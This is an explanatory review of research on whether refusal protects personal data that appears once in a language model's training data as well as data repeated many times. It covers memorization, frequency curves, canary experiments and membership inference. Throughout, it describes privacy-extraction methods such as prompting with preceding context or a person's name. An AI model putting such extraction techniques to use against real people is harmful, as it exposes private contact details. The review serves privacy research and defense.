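# Whether refusal protects rarely seen personal data as well as common data in language models

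## How a model can hold personal data and refuse to reveal it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. That writing is full of personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, address, phone number, job or illness. (Many papers say "personally identifiable information", or PII.) Models can sometimes reproduce these details on request, so developers train or instruct them to refuse. Refusing does not remove the details from the model. Some details appeared in the training data once and others hundreds of times, and few researchers have tested whether refusal protects both equally well.

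In an invented example, a stranger asks a chatbot for the phone numbers of two private individuals, Ruth Feld and Colin Marsh. Feld's mobile number appears on one web page, the contact list of a village choir. Marsh's number is in his email signature, and a public mailing-list archive holds fifty of his messages.

### From web page to reply

If the numbers enter the model at all, they enter during pretraining. The developer runs the collected text through the model as tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This process treats the digits after a name like any other tokens and doesn't mark them as private. It adjusts the weights towards Ruth's number once and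 towards Colin's fifty times.

That assumes all fifty copies end up in the training data. Before training, OpenAI leaves out sites that mainly aggregate personal information, removes duplicate content, and masks personal details that a detection tool finds, according to its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025). Colin's fifty messages might be reduced to ten, or his number might be removed from all of them. Frequency, written f below, therefore means how often a detail appears in the training data, which can differ greatly from how often it appears on the web.

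A pretrained model only continues text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, turns it into an assistant. Refusal training is part of this stage and uses examples or rewards that favor declining certain requests. OpenAI fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when the information is already online. The rule is in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant gives out a mayor's office phone number but declines to give her personal one.

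Filtering the training data could not make that distinction as precisely. According to OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card*, most effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

A privacy prompt is an instruction, placed before the conversation, to withhold personal data. It requires no training. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tested a similar method, in which the text before the request contains examples of the model declining to disclose such data. One written rule of this kind, in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), requires the model to refuse whenever a user tries to obtain someone's personally identifiable information. When in doubt, the model must refuse or keep to public, non-identifying information.

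A model doesn't have to lose personal data to refuse to reveal it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, points out that output filters block a detail from the reply but leave it in the weights. Refusal training does change the weights, but it rewards the model for declining, and a model can learn to decline while the data remains in its weights.

A chatbot can also give out a phone number that its weights never held. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes getting an old address and an old number from the chatbot. Such a reply may come from the weights or from a web page the chatbot has just searched, and its wording may not show which. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, count the regurgitation of training data as only one of five kinds of privacy incident, alongside exposed chat logs, leaks through AI agents, the inference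 of personal traits from innocuous material, and the gathering of scattered facts from the web. They argue that the most pressing harms lie outside memorization. They may be right, but the question about Ruth and Colin is about regurgitation, because frequency in the training data bears directly on it.

### Stored, recalled or guessed

Memorization means a measurable trace of a particular training example in the model, whether or not anyone can get the model to output the example. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives one exact, counterfactual definition of this trace. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and test them all on one example, say the choir page. The trace is the average performance of the models whose subset included the page minus the average performance of those whose subset lacked it. A positive difference means that training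 on the page itself improved performance on it, beyond whatever the models learned about choirs and phone numbers in general.

Extraction means getting the model to output a true detail that was in its training data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, only for cases where the attacker knows nothing about the training data. It uses "reconstruction" for cases where the attacker knows the surrounding text and wants the missing piece. The stranger who already has Ruth's name is doing something closer to reconstruction. The definition above covers both.

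A model can memorize much more text than anyone could practically extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, on the novel *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage from a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. The model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the text had at least a 95% chance of being produced word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reach the same chance. So a stranger's failure to obtain Ruth's number does not show that the model lacks it.

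A guess can also be mistaken for a memory. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-Neo-1.3B with 5,000 prompts of the kind that invite an email address. An average run produced 1,632 distinct strings in the format of an email address, of which 27 matched addresses in the part of the training data that the researchers could check. Of 939 strings in the format of a phone number, 15 matched. Even a match doesn't prove that the model memorized the address, since it can arrive at a real one by following a pattern such as first name, dot, last name. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a correct guess still exposes a real person's contact details. But the difference between recalling and guessing matters a lot when studying the effect of frequency, because a guess from a naming pattern works equally well for an address that appeared fifty times, once or never.

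Nearly all of the reported leakage is guesswork, according to *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), who tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. For each request they measured overlap, which is the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target, as a fraction of the target's length. When the largest model was given the original context of an email address, the average overlap was 0.90 when it completed the address correctly and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers the figures were 0.85 and 0.18, and many of the successes came from prompts that already contained a fax number or an extension differing from the target by a digit or two. When the prompt supplied a name instead of the original text, roughly 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the person's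 name. With low-overlap prompts, recovery fell almost to zero.

This is a good reason to distrust raw counts of leaked emails, but a weaker reason to think the details are absent from the weights. The largest of the three models has only 13 billion parameters, and the tests examined only the models' outputs. Discarding every high-overlap case also discards any address that was both guessable and memorized.

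To avoid throwing those cases away, Cooper and colleagues propose running the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have memorized. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the opening of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, measured on newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization. With fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. False positives are therefore a greater problem for personal details, which are mostly short, although ten arbitrary digits are much harder to guess than an address built from a name. A careful test of Ruth's number would include people whose numbers were never in the training data.

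### Answer rate and recall rate

Two things have to happen before the stranger gets a true number. The model has to answer, and the answer has to be right. The answer rate, A, is the share of requests for a detail that the model answers instead of refusing. The recall rate, R, is the share of those answers that contain the true detail, lucky guesses included. Residual leakage, L, is the share of all requests that yield the true detail with the defense in place. For details of frequency f,

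L(f) = A(f) × R(f).

This notation is specific to this report. The equation separates two quantities that a single "leak rate" combines, but it is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also scores leaks and refusals separately, but its tests put the personal data in the conversation, not in the training data.

Refusal affects A, while frequency affects R. In models without refusal training, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered a far larger share of the email addresses that occurred fifty times or more than of those that occurred once. It is unclear whether frequency also affects A. The Model Spec's rule depends on the kind of information, the context and whether the person is a public figure, and it does not mention how often a detail appears online. A model that followed the rule perfectly would refuse requests about Ruth and Colin alike.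 However, trained behavior can depart from the written rule, and a model might treat a much-repeated number as more public or reveal it more readily.

A is hard to measure because a model that has nothing to reveal also reveals nothing. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited what commercial AI agents disclose from their stored memory of users. The agents did not disclose the detail in 69.5% and 68.4% of cases in two settings that retained some of that memory, and in 85.8% of cases in a third setting. The paper warns against reading the rise as more refusal. The same mistake is possible when comparing Ruth with Colin. A reply of "I don't have that number" may well be true in Ruth's case, and a researcher who scores it as a refusal will make refusal look better on rare data than it is. A fair test should also compare the same kind of detail, such as phone numbers with phone numbers, because refusals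 in the same audit were much more common for identifiers (31.3%) than for preferences (4.8%).

"Protects as well" can mean that the model refuses equally often for rare and common data, that refusal cuts leakage by the same proportion, or that the same amount of leakage remains afterwards. In an invented example, strangers make 1,000 requests for numbers like Ruth's and 1,000 for numbers like Colin's. Without refusal training, the model answers every request and gets 2% of the first group and 40% of the second right. After refusal training, it declines 90% of the requests in each group.

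| | Seen once | Seen fifty times |
|---|---|---|
| True numbers given out, no refusal | 20 | 400 |
| Requests answered, with refusal | 100 | 100 |
| True numbers given out, with refusal | 2 | 40 |
| Reduction in leakage | 90% | 90% |
| Residual leakage | 0.2% | 4% |

Although the refusal rates and proportional reductions are the same for both groups, people like Colin remain twenty times as exposed as people like Ruth. Different refusal rates can also leave the two groups equally exposed. If the model refused 95% of requests for numbers seen fifty times but none for numbers seen once, residual leakage would be 2% in both groups. Ruth would then be as safe as Colin, even though refusal had done nothing to protect her.

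Leakage can fall by different proportions even when refusal rates are equal. The table's figures hold only if the model refuses requests it would have got right as often as requests it would have got wrong. If the 100 answers in the first column instead included 10 of the 20 true numbers, the model would still refuse 90% of the time, but leakage would fall by only half. R has to be measured with the defense switched on, because a figure from an undefended model may mislead.

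If each request were an independent draw, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ, so a hundred tries would raise 0.2% to about 18% and 4% to about 98%. But an average of 0.2% could equally mean that the model reveals the numbers of two people in a thousand every time and never reveals the other 998, however often anyone asks.

### What counts as rare

So far "rare" has described a string with a low count in the training data, and f measures only that. Each study sets its own threshold for a low count. The count is harder to define for an illness than for a phone number, because people can describe an illness in many ways. It also misses details that are common individually but rare in combination. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

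A rare person, meaning someone with little presence on the web, is different from a rare string. Colin may be nearly invisible online apart from his signature, which would make his number a common string belonging to an obscure man. A film star's private number, leaked once, is a rare string even though the star's name is everywhere. Repetition also does not make a detail public. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an address that circulates among a group of email users, which many people know but which is still not public information. The theory of contextual integrity starts from cases like this and holds that privacy depends on the norms of the setting the information came from.

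"Rare" can also describe a member of a group that the training data under-represents, such as speakers of a language with little text online. Such a person may still have a phone number that has been copied many times and appear on many web pages in that language. Findings on whether models memorize more about these groups are mixed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, those with less training text tend to show more memorization. Luo and colleagues found no systematic relationship between the amount of text available in a language and leakage of email addresses and phone numbers. These results need not conflict, since the first concerns text in general and the second concerns personal details that the models seldom recovered in any language. Both studies concern what a model can recall, not how often it answers requests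 for the personal data of a language's speakers.

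## How repetition in training makes personal details recoverable

Each copy of a detail in the training data pushes the model's weights a little further towards reproducing it, so repetition tends to raise the recall rate, R. None of the experiments that established this effect included refusal, so they measure what a model can recall but not the answer rate, A.

### How repeated copies add up

Suppose a training text contains Colin Marsh's name followed by his phone number. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 4.6 if that probability was 1% and 0.69 if it was 50%. The training algorithm works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. To a first approximation, a step of size η on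 a text z changes the loss on a text x by

−η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on each text. If z is another copy of x, the formula multiplies a gradient by itself. The product can't be negative, so the loss on x falls and Colin's digits become more probable after his name.

If z is some other text, the product can have either sign, and the model may lose much of what it learned from one copy before it is trained on the next. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured both effects in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints. They simulated training updates at those checkpoints and calculated how closely each update aligned with the direction that would reduce the loss on a given sequence. A score of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means no effect.

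In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorized sequences that occurred more than five times scored 0.3 to 0.4 on average with updates from their own copies, compared with about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorized. But updates from the rest of the training data increasingly raised the loss on the frequent memorized sequences. Eichin and colleagues conclude that these sequences need repetition because other text keeps overwriting them.

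In tests on the model OLMo-7B, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that what the model gains from seeing a fact fades with further training steps according to a power law. Most of the forgetting comes early, and the remainder fades more and more slowly. If Ruth Feld's number appears once, near the start of training, the gain has the rest of training in which to fade. Colin's fifty copies are scattered through the data, so the model usually sees a new one before the gain from the last one has faded.

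### Why recall can appear suddenly

The probability a model assigns to a phone number can rise steadily for a long time before a stranger who asks for it gets anything useful, because every digit must be correct. If the model produces ten digits one at a time, the probability of the whole number is the product of the ten digits' probabilities. At 50% per digit, the model gets the number right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time.

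Researchers usually use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and this makes the threshold even sharper. If a wrong digit has a probability of 31% and the right one has 30%, greedy decoding fails every time. One more small update can reverse the order, and then it succeeds every time, provided that the other nine digits are already the most probable in their positions. Most tests also require an exact match over a long stretch. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a common choice is to supply 50 tokens and require the next 50.

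Eichin and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned sequences gradually. After 10,000 training steps, its top choice was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in sequences that it would eventually memorize. Success on the strict test, which required 32 correct tokens in a row, lagged behind. That test is also sensitive to small changes. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as extractable failed when Eichin and colleagues retested them, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software caused the failures.

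All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain all of the suddenness. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the wording varied each time it appeared. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of these facts when biographies made up 30% of the training text or less. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of them. The jump also appeared in the loss, which measures partial progress, so the scoring can't have created it.

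Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity. A model that minimizes its average loss does best to spend capacity wherever it reduces that average most. A fact that makes up a tiny share of the text contributes little to the average, so the model gains more by improving its predictions of ordinary web text. Once the fact's share passes a threshold, learning it becomes worthwhile. In their theory the threshold is

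f* ∝ 1 / M^(α+1),

where M is the size of the model and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The f* here is a share of the training text, not a count of copies. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283 and the experiments gave 1.152, which means that a model ten times as large would learn facts about one-fourteenth as frequent.

Extra training made little difference below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20% of the text and trained a 70-million-parameter model for much longer. After about 3,000 passes over each biography, the model still recalled almost nothing.

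The threshold described above applies to a single detail or to many similar ones. If some strings become recoverable after three copies and others only after 300, the average will rise gradually even if each string changes abruptly. Differences in the mix of strings are probably one reason the curves researchers have measured range from gentle to very steep.

### The first frequency curves

Most later claims about frequency come from two papers published in February 2022. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the string follows some k-token text in the training data and the model outputs the string when given that text under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, a model completes "My phone number is" with a number that followed those words in training.

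They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models, on the Pile, the public dataset it had learned from. They sorted sequences by how often each occurred, from 2 to about 900 times, and drew 1,000 sequences of each length for every narrow range of counts. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and had to reproduce those 50 exactly. The share it reproduced rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count:

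E(f) ≈ a + b log f.

On a log-linear curve, going from 10 copies of a string to 100 raises the share of strings reproduced by as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. Models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times. The 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of strings that occurred 100 times when it had 150 tokens of context.

The result depends heavily on how much context the tester supplies. Across the whole test set, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Good guessing explains only a small part of these figures, because GPT-2, trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the same sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

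In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate large amounts of text without any context, then counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the models reproduced text in proportion to their training data, the ratio would be 10. A ratio of 1,000 corresponds to frequency growing with about the cube of the number of copies over that range.

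Kandpal and colleagues also found that doubling the number of epochs, or full passes through the data, roughly tripled the expected number of times the 117-million-parameter model reproduced a sequence, regardless of how often the sequence appeared in the dataset. The number of times a model is trained on a detail therefore depends on epochs as well as copies, so five copies over three epochs make fifteen exposures.

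These curves measure different things, so one can flatten as copies accumulate while the other gets steeper. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of strings that a model could complete from their real context, which can't exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a string appeared unprompted, which is extremely rare for a single copy and so has a lot of room to grow. A stranger who knows only Colin's name can supply some context, but much less than the original email, so neither curve gives the stranger's chance of success. Later work with prompts, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), also found diminishing returns from extra repetitions in an ordinary left-to-right model.

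Neither 2022 paper could fully separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the kind of text that tends to be frequent. Software licenses and stock phrases occur more often than private phone numbers, but they may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with T5, a family of models that learns by filling in deleted words. T5 memorized at least 6.2% of the sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times but less than 5.1% of those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The less frequent group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

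### Email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning

An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding how often each detail appears. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) did so in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* with 800 canaries, which were email addresses and phone numbers from records otherwise kept out of the training data. Two hundred canaries appeared once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. Another 1,000 never entered training and served as a comparison.

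The researchers added the canaries to 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a passage. They then fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for three epochs, so one copy of a canary meant three exposures and fifty copies meant 150. To test a canary, they gave the model the text that preceded it in training and counted a success if the right address or number appeared anywhere in the greedy output. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

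| Copies in the fine-tuning data | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

These are the figures for ordinary fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues also tested gradient clipping and differential privacy, which changed the curves. (VaultGemma's developers had already used differential privacy in its pretraining.)

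LLaMA-3.2-1B recalled almost nothing at two copies and nearly everything at twenty. Gemma-3-1B was still close to zero at ten copies and recalled more than half only at fifty. At ten copies, the recall rate ranged from 0% to 88% depending only on the model. Developers therefore can't reliably use results from one model to predict how many copies another model needs before it recalls a detail.

Each repetition level used different canaries, so the most repeated group might have happened to contain strings that were easier to extract. To check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 canaries at each of five levels. Average extraction was 0 at one copy, 0.36 at five, 0.90 at ten, 0.95 at twenty and 0.98 at fifty. Forty-nine of the 50 went from unrecoverable at low counts to recoverable by fifty copies. This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the increase, at least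 in that model.

With 200 canaries, the zeros in the top row are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Drawing ten random outputs per canary instead of one greedy output raised Gemma-2-2B's rate for single copies from 0.8% to 2.2%, but most of the other figures changed little.

Training settings mattered far more. In a separate set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose settings for each model by its performance on the tasks. Gemma-3-1B recalled an average of 29.8% of single-copy canaries and 93.6% of those with ten copies. The single-copy result varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 20.4 percentage points. VaultGemma-1B's recall rose from 0% to 95.8% at ten copies and from 0% to 4.4% at one. The table therefore doesn't prove that a single appearance is safe, since the same models recalled some single-copy canaries under different training settings.

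An experiment on a larger model also found high recall from few copies. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) mixed 100 fictional records into 1,000 math problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) for six epochs. With three copies of each record, the undefended model gave the correct email address for 86% of the records and the correct email address, phone number and account number together for 77%. Three copies were a much larger share of this dataset than they would have been of Noor and colleagues' data, and the model saw each copy twice as many times.

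Both experiments made recall easier for the person asking because the prompts matched the training examples. One of the training tasks used by Noor and colleagues was also to output personal details. The recall rates therefore come from models trained to output the kind of information that refusal training teaches a model to withhold.

### A trace in the weights is a poor guide to extraction

Noor and colleagues also tested whether the usual statistical signs of memorization identify the canaries that a model will reveal. Many privacy audits rely on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers commonly report the results as AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen canary the model revealed has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and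 1.0 is perfect.

Across all runs with ordinary fine-tuning or clipping alone, a score based on the model's loss reached 0.691. A related score called Exposure, which ranks a canary against similar strings that were not in training, reached 0.689. A more elaborate membership test called Window-Based Comparison reached only 0.544, although it had distinguished training canaries from unseen ones with scores above 0.96 in several models.

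That contrast is partly misleading, because the scores above 0.96 came from the runs with settings chosen for each model. In the ordinary fine-tuning runs that produced the table, Window-Based Comparison was a mediocre membership test, with scores between 0.514 and 0.738. The comparison with plain frequency is more informative. Based on the extraction rates for LLaMA-3.2-1B, the number of copies alone would separate extracted from unextracted canaries with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.695 for the loss-based score. A likely reason is that loss also depends on how predictable a text was before the model saw it.

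Membership tests also work poorly on rare data. Kandpal and colleagues found that three such tests were close to chance on sequences that appeared only once in the training data. With the threshold set to flag only 0.1% of unseen text, the best test detected 10% of single-copy sequences and up to 60% of heavily repeated ones. A negative membership test, like a failed extraction, is therefore weak evidence that Ruth's number left no trace.

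### Invented biographies in pretraining

Ruth's and Colin's numbers would enter a model during pretraining, where a detail is mixed with billions of tokens of other text. The best controlled evidence on pretraining comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model was trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They assigned each passage's count at random. They first removed web documents that overlapped with the longer passages, so the counts were close to exact.

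The passages included biographies of fictional people, each with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and long random identifier. The tests varied in how much the questioner already knew. In the easiest, the model had the text before and after the missing detail and chose the detail from 10 candidates, or 15 for email addresses. In a harder test it had only the text before the detail, and in the hardest only the person's name. In both harder tests, the model either chose from candidates in the same way or generated the detail itself.

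Given the most context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens came close to 100% accuracy on details with only 16 copies in the training data. Accuracy was much lower when the model was given only the name, as it would be by the stranger, who doesn't have the rest of Colin's email.

The kind of detail made a large difference too:

- **Email addresses** were recoverable in every format. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address from a list of close lookalikes 86% of the time for highly repeated biographies.
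- **Random identifiers** came out when the model had the whole preceding biography, but never when it had only the name. The model tended to continue with some general statement about the person instead.
- **Occupations** were harder. When the model knew only the name and nationality, it chose the right one less than half the time even at high counts, while its accuracy on most other details was nearly perfect.
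- **Nationalities** were often guessable from the name, even for models that had never seen the biographies.

A model can therefore store several facts from the same page but output only some of them, depending on the question. Wei and colleagues used biographies with zero copies in the training data to distinguish recall of someone's nationality from a correct guess.

Colin's number always follows the same signature, but many personal details appear in varied wording. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrased biographies and found that this variation did not protect people. At high repetition counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recovering details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Counting or removing only identical passages would miss this kind of repetition.

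When Wei and colleagues put the same biographies into 500 billion tokens of training text instead of 100 billion, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test, an effect they call dilution. This fits the finding that other text overwrites a detail between appearances, since the gaps between appearances are five times as long in the larger training set.

Timing had a similar effect. In 1-billion-parameter models, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the end, while passages that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than the same passages spread throughout. Two people whose numbers occur equally often can therefore face different risks, depending on when those numbers appear in training.

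Training on a single copy of a biography left a faint trace in the largest model. A membership test based on loss distinguished these biographies from unseen ones with a score of 0.538, barely above chance. The score was 0.652 for four copies, 0.897 for sixteen and 1.0 for sixty-four. The trace from a single copy doesn't mean that anyone could have extracted the personal details in it.

Sixteen copies were enough for near-perfect recall in one of these models, but 3,000 exposures were not enough in the small model that Gu and colleagues trained. The small model had less than a hundredth as many parameters and had to learn 320,000 biographies. The number of copies that makes a personal detail recoverable therefore depends on the size of the model, the amount of other text and how the developer trains the model.

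Today's largest models are trained on more text, which makes each detail harder to memorize, but their size lets them memorize details after fewer repetitions. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as in their largest run. Carlini and colleagues expected models much larger than theirs to memorize many sequences that occur only a few times. None of these experiments was large enough to show which effect is stronger for a phone number that appears once.

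### Most personal details are rare

Very few details in real collections of text appear as often as Colin's number. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) counted the addresses in a random sample of 10,000 messages from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the collapsed energy company's emails. They found 24,480 different addresses, most of which appeared once or twice, while one appeared 879 times. With about six addresses per message, each address appeared roughly two and a half times on average, which is more than the typical person's address did and far less than the most exposed person's.

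Frequency doesn't always predict leakage in natural data like this. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found it a poor predictor in fine-tuning data without seeded canaries. Even where recall does rise steeply with repetition, a low recall rate can affect many people when most people's details appear only rarely. Gemma-2-2B's 0.8% recall rate for single copies would expose 80 of every 10,000 people whose details appear once.

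The skew also affects which people researchers should ask about. Carlini and colleagues chose sequences by how often they were repeated, because a purely random sample of 50,000 would have contained too few highly repeated ones to measure. A test of refusal on randomly chosen Enron addresses would have the same flaw, since nearly all of the requests would concern people like Ruth, whose addresses appear rarely. A low average leak rate could then hide a high rate for the few people like Colin, whose addresses appear often.

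## Why some rare details are recalled and some common ones are not

In the controlled experiments, researchers varied the number of copies and kept most other things fixed. Real documents differ in many other ways, and the number of copies can be a poor guide to which of their details a model will output. The clearest example comes from *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, in which Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic financial documents, pathology reports and 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital.

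### Names in hospital letters

A discharge summary is a letter about a patient's treatment, written for the doctor who takes over. The researchers trained the model to write the section on follow-up care from each letter. The letters contained names, but the researchers masked them in the text the model had to produce, so training never required it to output one. To test for memorization, they gave the model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter.

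They then plotted how often each name came out against how often it occurred in the training data. The best straight line was

extractions = 0.047 × occurrences + 1.124,

with an R² of 0.237. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for. The number of occurrences therefore accounted for less than 24% of the variation in extractions, and a hundred extra occurrences went with fewer than five extra extractions.

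The way Szep and colleagues counted extractions probably explains part of this weak relationship. They counted an output if it matched any name in the dataset, even if a different name came next in the letter. The original Llama 3.2 1B, which was not trained on the letters, produced 9,638 such matches. The fine-tuned model behind the plot produced only 6,995, so many of its matches may simply have been plausible German names. When only the correct name counted, the fine-tuned model produced 29 matches and the original model 25. The plot also shows only one training run, and four others with different random seeds produced between 7,043 and 13,307 matches.

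The position of a name in the letter also mattered. Names in the headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about ten times as large. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. For example, a clinic director's name may appear at the top of thousands of letters without helping the model plan anyone's follow-up care.

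This result is consistent with the controlled curves. Noor and colleagues showed that extra copies of the same string raise recall. But they deliberately removed most other differences between strings, so their experiment can't show how much of the variation in real documents comes from repetition. The hospital data can, at least for one model and one way of counting. Repetition could still have an effect that these data hide, because the most frequent names also appeared where the model learned least.

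A straight line also fits poorly when recall rises with the number of copies and then levels off. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that higher frequency barely changed the scores of text a model had already memorized, but substantially changed the scores of other text. If Colin Marsh's number is already recoverable after twenty copies, another thirty add little.

### The same detail, asked for differently

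Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested how much the prompt affects GPT-Neo's recall of email addresses. They used the addresses of 3,238 people in the Enron corpus, which is part of the model's training data. The 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 5.5% of the addresses correctly when given the 50 tokens before each one, and 8.8% when given 200.

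When the prompt contained only the person's name and a few generic words, the model got at most one address right out of 3,238. With the same weights and names, a longer prompt that imitated the text around addresses in the corpus raised this to 40.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized many addresses but only weakly associated them with their owners. Ruth Feld's number could be stored the same way, so that the model would produce it when prompted with the preceding text from the choir's contact list, but not when given only her name. That would give her some protection, because anyone who has the preceding text can probably read her number on the same page.

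Recall also depends on the kind of detail. Before fine-tuning, the model that Szep and colleagues used correctly completed 775 postcodes in the discharge summaries, but only 19 different ones. After fine-tuning on the real letters, it correctly completed 30 postcodes. This apparent leakage fell, probably because the original model had been guessing common postcodes and the fine-tuned one did so less often. The number of correct dates hardly changed.

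### How much a single page contributes

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write the counterfactual definition of memorization, which compares models trained with and without an example, as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S],

where S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's accuracy on the example x.

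Training a separate pair of models for every document would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 small models to score all the documents in a dataset. They trained each model on a random quarter of about two million documents.

Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and pages that mixed languages, scored highest. One report in capitals scored 0.65, a news story about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

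Repetition lowers this score. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorization was −0.39. If Colin's fifty emails are separate documents, for example, a model that misses one still trains on about twelve of the others, since each subset contains a quarter of the data. It may well learn his number anyway, so the missing email makes little difference. Ruth's number appears on only one page, so a model trained without that page can't learn it.

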